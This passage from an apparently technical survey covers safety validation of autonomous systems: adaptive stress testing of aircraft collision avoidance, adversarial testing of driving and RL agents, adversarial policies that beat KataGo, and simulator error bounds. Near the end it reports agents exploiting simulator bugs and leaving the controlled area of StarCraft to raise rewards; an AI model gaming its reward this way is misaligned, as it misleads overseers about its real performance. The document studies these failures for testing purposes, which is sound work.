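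Suppose a worker's walking speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. The probability density is 2 if speed is measured in metres per second, but 0.02 if it is measured in centimetres per second. If the simulator draws a new speed at each of 50 steps, switching from metres to centimetres divides the density of the whole path by 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, although the worker's behaviour is the same.

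Densities can still be used to rank paths that have the same starting position, variables and number of steps. Comparing paths of different lengths is less reliable because each extra step multiplies the product by another density, so a change of units can reverse the order. The product also leaves out the probability of the starting position. In the differential test, one ACAS X failure had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, by far the highest of the examples described, but Lee and colleagues consider that kind of encounter very rare in practice.

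Each AST search returns only one path or a few, so it does not give a failure rate, which adds up the probabilities of all the paths that fail, from all starting positions. The figure of 18 out of 100 is not a failure rate either, because an adversary chose the manoeuvres. In ordinary simulations of about six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS.

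### How the simulator shapes the failures

The adversary can use only disturbances that the simulator contains. In the ACAS X study, the sensors had no noise, so the search could not find a failure caused by a bad altitude reading. The simulated pilots always obeyed, starting to respond five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after any later one. A pilot who ignores an instruction, or takes ten seconds to react, may cause failures that this search could not find.

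The simulator also made some failures look more likely than they are. It left out traffic alerts, which tell pilots about nearby aircraft well before the first instruction to manoeuvre. In some of the near collisions, two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. Lee and colleagues say such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots would have received a traffic alert.

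The five-second delay produced another questionable group of failures. During the delay, a simulated pilot continued with the manoeuvre the adversary had chosen. Some therefore flew hard in the direction opposite to the one instructed and then obeyed the instruction perfectly, which real pilots don't normally do. Someone who knows aviation has to check each failure before the developers change the system, because a change that prevents an unrealistic near collision can add unnecessary alerts to ordinary flights.

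### Faster testing for driving

Tree search starts from scratch for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer instead trained a neural network as the adversary, so that it could apply what it learned from one starting position to others. In their simulator, a car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps information from earlier steps, so it needs only the starting conditions and its own previous action, not the simulator's internal state.

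The researchers varied the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and split each of the five starting variables into two ranges, which made 32 combinations. The network found a collision in all 32, compared with 21 for tree search. However, the tree search ran only from the midpoint of each combination, while the network could try many starting points and keep the best result. From the same midpoints, the network found 25 collisions. The collisions it found were also more likely on average, by the study's measure.

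That measure was the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single variable is the number of standard deviations from the average. Adding up these distances doesn't give quite the same ranking as multiplying probabilities. For example, four actions that are each one standard deviation from the average have the same total distance as one action four standard deviations away and three average actions. But under a normal distribution, the four small deviations are about 400 times as likely.

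In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted to estimate a crash rate as well as find crashes. In their tests, the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, and a neural network controls when one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre and with what probability.

Such a network is hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning because almost all driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed the states where no crash was possible in the near future and joined the rest together. In a simpler experiment that only rewarded causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

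They used importance sampling to recover the ordinary crash rate, weighting each crash by its probability in normal traffic divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously on 1 in 10,000 normal drives but on 1 in 10 test drives. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as one-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test drives produce 20 such crashes, the estimated rate in normal traffic is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000.

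On a simulated two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues' method needed an average of 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to a set precision. Ordinary simulation gave the same rate but needed 190 million tests, about 2,100 times as many. Across their experiments, they report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on physical tracks, with virtual traffic around it.

The training method affected accuracy as well as speed. When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same policy they were updating, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy. They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match, on average, the crash rate in the simulated normal traffic. Any errors in that traffic model carry over to the estimates.

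### When the agent's reward is a poor guide

Many testing methods search for situations in which a trained agent earns little reward, on the assumption that these are close to failures. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) shows why this works poorly once an agent is good. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns 500 points, so a start that nearly led to failure scores the same as an easy one. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, some safe starting conditions earn low rewards and draw the search away from the real failures.

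Lin and colleagues' method, Priority Random Testing, instead uses a person's knowledge of the task. The tester names the starting conditions that should be hardest, such as a pole that is already tilted and moving fast. The program tries these first but also spreads its tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. The table shows the average number of tests needed to find a first failure, over 20 repetitions. The agents failed in between 0.06% and 0.23% of random tests. MDPFuzz is one of the methods guided by reward.

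| Task | Priority Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

MDPFuzz did much worse than random testing on Cart Pole but was the best method on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The failures on Mountain Car lay inside a region of low reward, so searching for low reward led to them. The tester's guess about the hardest starting position was also slightly wrong. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, Priority Random Testing did not differ significantly from two of the other methods guided by reward.

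AST is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use the agent's own reward. But it does depend on the miss distance, and a poorly chosen one can misdirect its search too.

### Predicting failures from the training log

Even a well-aimed search can take a lot of computation if every candidate needs a full simulation. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by predicting which starting conditions will cause a failure. It trains a world model on the log of the agent's training. The model learns how the environment changes and how the agent acts, so it can play out a whole episode without running the environment or the agent.

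For each candidate starting condition, the model generates several episodes. At each step, it estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. If an episode has a 70% probability of ending at step 10, with a 90% chance of failure, and a 30% probability of ending at step 20, with a 10% chance of failure, its score is 0.66 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). DreamTest averages the scores of each candidate's episodes, then runs the highest-scoring candidates in the real simulator to check whether they fail.

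Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The table compares the best version of DreamTest with the strongest competing method, averaged over ten repetitions. The last column shows how many of the log's pass or fail labels changed when the finished agent repeated the same tests.

| Task | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best competitor | Gain | Labels that changed |
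|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 2.0% |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% | 7.9% |
| Driving from camera images | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | 10.0% |

The gains in parking and driving are statistically significant, but the gain on the humanoid is not. The humanoid's starting pose may largely determine whether it falls, in which case predicting the rest of the episode would add little. When Xu and colleagues removed the generated episodes and predicted failure directly from the starting conditions, accuracy fell by more than half on the driving task but hardly changed on the humanoid.

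The changed labels are a problem for any method that learns from training logs. A log records failures by earlier versions of the policy, and the finished agent may have learned to avoid them. In the parking task, 71 of the logged failures, more than half, became passes, and 20 passes became failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers repeated each test only once.

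Counting failures can also mislead when a search starts from known ones. In one version of the driving test, DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. A failure that counts as new may still have the same cause as an old one.

DreamTest chooses only the starting conditions and doesn't estimate how likely they are. It can give developers a varied set of failures to investigate, but unlike AST, it doesn't indicate which are most probable.

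Predictions of where one agent will fail may not hold for another. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies tests designed around a surrogate, a stand-in for the real agent. It defines the surrogate-to-real gap in a state as the real agent's probability of failing there minus the predicted probability. The method updates the prediction as results come in. It also draws a fixed share of tests from the ordinary distribution of situations, so it can still test states that the surrogate handled safely.

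### Failures that no policy could avoid

A failed test reveals a flaw in a policy only if a better policy could have passed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) checks this by giving each test to several trained policies. It keeps a test only if at least one policy passes, and scores the test's difficulty by the share of policies that fail. If four out of five policies fail, the score is 0.8. If all five fail, the score is zero, because the test may be impossible. This rule can discard a useful test that a sixth policy would have passed.

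Some of the ACAS X failures raise the same question. In one encounter, an aircraft had a second below it and a third descending from above, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any system could have kept them apart. If the baseline in differential testing avoids a collision, that suggests the system under test could have avoided it too. But this isn't proof, because once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can then produce different manoeuvres in the two simulators.

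## Weaknesses that self-play left in Go programs

In Go, the simulator is exact, so a program's failures come from which positions its training covered and what the network learned from them, not from simulator errors such as wrong friction or a missing state variable.

Self-play was bound to leave some weak spots, though theory gave some reason to expect few. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play falls short of this ideal because training time and network size are limited, and nobody can compute perfect play on a full-size board. It was less clear whether anyone could find the weak spots with little computation.

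### Training an opponent against a frozen program

KataGo, created by David Wu, is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked its strongest network at the time, which had learned from about 57 million games. They estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits (simulations in the tree search) per move.

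Researchers froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played all its games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's tree search also differed from AlphaZero's, which uses one network to predict both sides' moves. At positions in the search tree where it was KataGo's turn, the adversary's program sampled a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. The researchers could query this network on any position but didn't use its weights. This method models KataGo as playing without search, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. Simulating KataGo's full search at every such position would have taken far too much computation.

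The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game to a strong opponent, so it trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. In the longest training run, the last stages also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The Go adversary is rewarded only for winning, so the failures it finds may be very unlikely in ordinary play. In adaptive stress testing, the adversary also gets extra reward for finding likelier failures.

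### The passing attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before scoring. KataGo trained under computer rules that score the board automatically. These rules remove dead stones only from provably secure areas, and an empty area bordered by both colours counts for neither player.

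The first adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with much of KataGo's territory worth nothing. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by 86.

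The simulator had the right rules, but KataGo's network misjudged an unfamiliar kind of position. Some observers suspected instead that KataGo was following human scoring conventions, but Wang and colleagues had turned off its optional features for human-style play, and it lost under rules that were common in its training. A neural network can learn to judge such positions. The adversary's much smaller network, which had trained on these games, predicted a 98.6% chance of winning them, close to the actual 98.8%.

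The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. A hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing while it could still change the result also stopped the attack. But the rule created a new weakness in standoffs where whichever player moves first loses stones. The right choice there is to pass, which the rule did not allow.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. These empty points are the group's liberties. A typical cyclic attack goes like this:

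1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than 100 moves, while KataGo builds a large lead elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which is enough to win the game.

For most of this time, KataGo could easily save the ring, and someone who had played for only a few months might see how. But KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

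The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took just under 14% of KataGo's training compute and less than 2% as many games.

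More search helped KataGo against an earlier version of the adversary. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from these games, each one where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the final version of the adversary set traps that took longer to complete, and in five positions from games the adversary won, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

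The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Amateurs can therefore beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo rather than by playing better Go.

People can use the flaw too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

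### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from cyclic positions he had selected by hand. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested networks trained this way and tried two further defences of their own.

Training on known positions stopped the original adversary from winning, but retuning that adversary against a defended network raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, the gift attack, which does not involve rings. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a spot where it then needs to capture one back. The recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so a group of the adversary's stones that had been dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the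 moves that the rule forbids.

Wu then added positions from the gift attack and the retuned cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues responded by training another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

The second defence was iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training the defender and training the adversary. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the updated defender. With at least 16 visits per move, the final defender usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But it was vulnerable to the adversary from the last round, which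 it had not trained against, and to another that the researchers trained separately.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from nearby points. Wu hypothesised that as information travels around a ring, such a network can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and judges the ring to be safe. A vision transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information in every layer. They trained one by self-play to about the level of the best human players, but a retuned cyclic adversary beat it too.

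The table shows how often each new attack won at different amounts of search by the defender. The last column gives the adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attack | Adversary's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
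| After nine rounds | Last round's adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The transformer's figure reached 467% because the transformer trained only briefly, while the adversary had already trained at length against KataGo. Retuning the adversary took 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and training the transformer took 563.

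### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play explores too little, because the program's only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way. Large rings are rare in normal play, so a program could misjudge them for millions of games without losing often enough to correct the error.

The evidence that self-play caused this weakness is mostly indirect. Several separately developed programs share it, and the transformer experiment makes convolution an unlikely sole cause. In one small-board position that Black was winning, the transformer with 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Still, the transformer had only 16 layers, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem. They also acknowledge that the cause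 could be deep learning in general. They didn't test a different training method, such as one with a varied population of opponents, so they can't tell whether the cause is self-play or deep learning in general.

The defended networks had trained on many cyclic positions, so lack of exposure can't fully explain the weakness. They learned to handle those positions but not slightly different rings, although a person who understands one version can usually defend against the others. Self-play probably explains why KataGo originally had so little practice with rings, but not why the added practice generalised so poorly.

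### How much the defences achieved

The defences stopped the attacks they were trained on and made some new ones harder. The original adversary won 97% of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. After KataGo had nine rounds of adversarial training, two separately trained adversaries won 4% and 5% at the same number of visits, although the last round's adversary won 59%.

Fixing a known weakness also took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as training the defenders. But a defender has to find and fix every practical attack, because an attacker can win with any one that still works.

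The compute needed for the next attack is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated, from the trend in one retuning run, that reaching a 90% win rate against KataGo's May 2023 network would take 10,000 GPU-days. A year later, Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 further GPU-days to reach 75% against a newer network with more adversarial training. The targets differ, but the result suggests that a slow attack doesn't rule out a faster one.

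One objection to these experiments is that the attackers could query the defender's network as often as they liked, which the operator of a closed system could prevent. This access mattered a great deal, since the adversary built for KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without retraining. Using a known attack requires much less access. Pelrine beat KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt at copying the larger ring, but had learned the method from an adversary trained with unlimited queries. Limiting queries would therefore probably do more to prevent the discovery of attacks than their reuse. Developers have unlimited access to their own programs, so the objection doesn't weaken the case for testing them with this method.

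### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Cyclic groups remained a problem after these experiments. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published by March 2026, includes them among the things that Go programs still struggle with. KataGo's public training run was still going in May 2026, according to its release notes.

Around the start of August 2026, KataGo adopted a new network design based on transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Some evidence suggests that such designs also help with circular patterns. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that combines transformer and convolutional layers, and reports success with these patterns.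 However, Tseng and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the same design that found it more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

KataGo's new networks may be harder to exploit for the same reason, but neither strong play in ordinary games nor good results against old adversaries can establish this, because earlier networks achieved both and still lost to adversaries trained specifically against them.

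## How errors in simulated dynamics grow over time

KataGo lost games even though its simulator computed every move correctly. A robot's simulator, unlike KataGo's, usually gets the dynamics slightly wrong at each step, and these errors build up over an episode. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's value in a simulator and its value in the real environment.

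### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares two Markov decision processes, the real environment and the simulator. They have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, but their transition probabilities and rewards can differ. The same policy runs in both. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, describe the simulator's errors with two numbers:

- ε_T is the transition error. For each state, take the difference between the real and simulated probability of every possible next state, ignoring signs, and add these differences up. ε_T is the largest total for any state.
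- ε_R is the largest difference between the real and simulated expected reward in any state.

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the policy's real value V and its simulated value V̂ satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A reward error changes the reward by at most ε_R at each step, so its total effect grows in proportion to the horizon. The effect of a transition error can grow with the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition can occur at any step and can change the rewards at all later steps.

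According to *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), some methods run a policy inside a learned simulator for fewer than 10 steps at a time because of this squared growth.

### A tighter bound from overlapping distributions

Over long horizons, the original bound can exceed the highest value any policy could have. Lobel and Parr found a tighter bound by tracking how much the real and simulated state distributions overlap.

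To calculate the overlap, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each state and add them up. Suppose the real robot is at the shelf with probability 0.7 and at the packing station with probability 0.3, while the simulator gives 0.9 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The differences in probability add up to 0.4, and the overlap is always 1 minus half that total. A single step from the same state therefore leaves an overlap of at least 1 − ε_T/2. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

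1. Both runs start in the same state, so the overlap is 1.
2. At every step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the remaining overlap survives. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t.
3. Where the distributions overlap, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. Elsewhere they can differ by 1, the full range. The difference in expected reward at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t.
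4. Multiplying each step's difference by γ^t and adding them all up gives the bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

In effect, the original proof adds ε_T/2 to the misplaced probability at every step, instead of ε_T/2 times the probability that is still in the right place. If ε_T is 0.02, the misplaced probability reaches 100% after 100 steps and then keeps growing. The two bounds nearly agree when the errors are very small.

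### A safe state that does not last

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no general bound can be tighter. In one version, the simulated agent stays in a safe state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. In reality, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of dropping into a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The simulator's probabilities of staying and dropping are each off by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. Its rewards are correct, so ε_R is zero.

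With γ = 0.99, the simulated value of the safe state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The real value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25, so the error is 49.75, which equals the tight bound. The original bound is 99.

Lobel and Parr explain this by treating discounting as a chance that the episode ends after each step. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the value as a 1% chance of ending. The real environment adds another 1% chance that the rewards stop. The combined chance is 1.99% per step, which roughly halves the expected number of rewards.

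The table shows how the same 1% mistake affects the value at three discount factors.

| γ | Simulated value | Real value | Error, equal to the tight bound | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 909.01 | 9,990 |

Over a short horizon, the simulator overestimates the value by 9%. At γ = 0.999, its estimate is about 11 times too high.

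This example is a worst case because the real agent can never recover. If it had a 10% chance at each step of returning to the safe state, the real value at γ = 0.99 would be 91.67 and the error would be only 8.33. A walking robot that can regain its balance after a stumble is therefore much less sensitive to small errors than one that falls and stays down.

Recovery also matters in imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's actions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, if the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow as T²ε over T steps, because each mistake can lead to situations that the expert never demonstrated. If the expert also provides the correct actions for situations that the learner reaches, the gap can grow only in proportion to T, provided that a single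 wrong action is easy to recover from.

### Why optimization makes the errors worse

The lemma concerns one policy running in two environments, but training also has to choose between policies. A faulty simulator can overestimate the return of the policy that training selects and underestimate the return of the policy that is really best, so the selected policy's real return can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the largest evaluation error.

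Suppose the simulator's value estimates can be wrong by up to 5. It gives the short warehouse route a value of 50 and the long route 49, but their real values are 45 and 54. An agent trained in the simulator chooses the short route, which is worth 9 less than the long one in reality. With the errors in the two-state example, the guarantee is very weak because it only limits the chosen policy's loss to 99.5 out of a possible 100.

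Errors do no harm here if they leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but rankings do change in practice. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained 2,304 policies for a four-legged research robot in simulation and tested some of them on the real robot. The selected policies had simulated speeds of 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All of them walked in the right direction on the robot, but the fastest in simulation came only sixth. Each policy ran for just ten minutes, so some of the reordering may be due to chance.

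Training also makes a policy more likely to rely on simulator errors that make the task easier than on those that make it harder. Suppose the simulator is right about 99 of the 100 corners in the warehouse, but lets the robot take the last one at full speed when the real robot would tip over half the time. A policy that turns one corner per trip, chosen at random, uses the faulty one on 1% of trips, so the simulator underestimates its failure rate by half a percentage point. A policy trained for speed may use that corner on every trip because it is the fastest in simulation. The simulator then underestimates the failure rate by 50 percentage points, although it is as accurate as before. If the simulator also made another corner harder than it really is, the policy would avoid that corner, so the two errors wouldn't cancel out.

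When training selects the policy with the highest simulated score, that score tends to be an overestimate, even if the simulator's errors are random and average zero. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top score will be about 3.2 points too high.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They also show how to look for policies that exploit these errors, by having an agent act in the real environment and rewarding it at each step by the size of the simulator's prediction error. If values change smoothly between similar states,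 the gap between any policy's real and simulated values is at most a constant times the best possible return in this task.

However, a large prediction error doesn't always matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that cannot predict the static may still give every policy the right value.

The policy also affects how relevant a learned simulator's training data are. Luo and colleagues give a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average error on the collected data instead of the largest error anywhere. Its bound has an extra term that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. A policy that scores highly in a new way may do so in states for which the simulator had little training data.

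### Agents that exploited simulator bugs

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts and published reports of unexpected AI behaviour. In a 2020 experiment, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The first version had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area.

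The agents then found errors in the physics. The seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

Learned simulators have errors of this kind too. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy in a world model of the video game Doom, where the task was to avoid fireballs. The policy learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed. It also received the world model's hidden state as input, which made these errors easier to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy would fail in the actual game.

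Sometimes the fault is in the software around the simulator. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the agents' rewards rose. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the agents play.

These accounts show that agents exploit many kinds of simulator, but not how often, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases. Most of these cases also occurred entirely within games, so the Open Ant is a better example of a bug that spoiled transfer to a real machine. In early experiments, some policies moved the simulated robot forward by rapidly jittering its feet, which did not work on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues then tested the simulation by sending rapid commands to the motors, and adjusted the softness and damping of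 the simulated contacts until the robot no longer slid along the ground.

They point out that learning directly on the robot avoids this problem, because the real dynamics determine the reward. But a system trained on real hardware can still rely on accidental features of the place where it trained. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which artificial evolution configured a real circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The resulting circuit instead acted as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers, so it would probably have failed in a room without computers.

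### Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

A simulator's dynamics can be wrong because the equations are right but a parameter value is wrong, such as too high a friction coefficient, or because the equations leave out a physical effect. *Physical AI* gives cable twisting and a soft gripper pad as examples of omitted effects that no choice of parameters can make up for. Other common omissions are backlash (the slack between gear teeth), delay and wear.

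If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, the warehouse robot, braking as hard as the floor allows, stops from 2 metres per second in 25 centimetres. If the real coefficient is 0.6, it needs 34 centimetres. Correcting the coefficient in the simulator corrects the stopping distance at every speed.

Now suppose the friction was right all along, but the real brake responds 0.2 seconds late and the simulator has no delay. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 65 centimetres to stop. An engineer could match this by lowering the simulated friction to 0.31, but the simulator would then be wrong at other speeds:

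| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulator with adjusted friction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 26 cm | 16 cm |
| 2 metres per second | 65 cm | 65 cm |
| 3 metres per second | 117 cm | 147 cm |

A policy trained in this simulator would brake too late at low speeds and too early at high ones. Randomizing friction during training would not add the missing delay.

To find such errors, *Physical AI* recommends sending the same commands to the simulator and the real robot and comparing their responses. After adjusting the parameters, engineers should repeat the comparison at speeds, loads and points of contact they did not use for the adjustment. If the error came from a wrong parameter, the correction will still work under the new conditions, but if the simulator lacks a mechanism, a new mismatch will appear, as in the table. The relevant mechanism must also noticeably affect the robot's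 behavior during the tests. Slow movements reveal little about how fast a motor responds, and a grasp that never slips reveals little about friction.

Whether a mechanism is missing depends on the simulator. A delay is a missing mechanism if the simulator cannot represent it, but if the simulator has a delay setting with the wrong value, the error is only a wrong parameter.

Lupu and colleagues encountered both kinds of error. They measured some parameters with simple equipment, finding the friction coefficient (0.6) by placing the robot on a tilted plate of the floor material and estimating the stiffness of the joints by pressing a leg against a kitchen scale. But their simulator did not yet include the one-step delay they observed in the cheaper of the robot's two motor types.

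Other effects developed as the robot was used. Walking wore holes in its feet, which the researchers covered with rubbery "socks". It also ground fine dust from the wooden floor. The dust changed the friction, so even a carefully measured coefficient could become wrong. In a test with a heavy load, one of the cheaper motors overheated and shut down after about 30 minutes.

The simulation lemma does not directly cover effects like overheating, because it assumes that the simulator and the real environment have the same states. If the simulator has no variable for temperature, just as the driving simulator had none for ambulances, the real transition probabilities depend on something the simulator leaves out, and a single ε_T no longer describes the error.

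### Playing Breakout through a camera

The lemma also takes for granted that the policy observes the state correctly. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested what happens when both observation and timing change. They built a benchmark for the "autonomous internet of things" (AIoT), meaning networks of sensors, computers and devices that act without human control. The task is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They used three versions:

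- In the simulation, the agent receives the game's image directly, and the game waits for each action.
- In the camera system, the agent sees the game through a camera pointed at a screen. The game still waits for each action.
- In the full system, the game runs on another computer at 60 frames per second without waiting. The agent watches through a camera and plays through a device that imitates a keyboard and holds each key for 116 milliseconds, or about seven frames.

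Zhou and colleagues trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. They tested the simulation-trained agent in all three versions, and each of the other two only in the version it was trained in. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human player. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores from 100 test episodes.

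| Test system | Agent trained in simulation | Agent trained on the test system | Training time on the test system |
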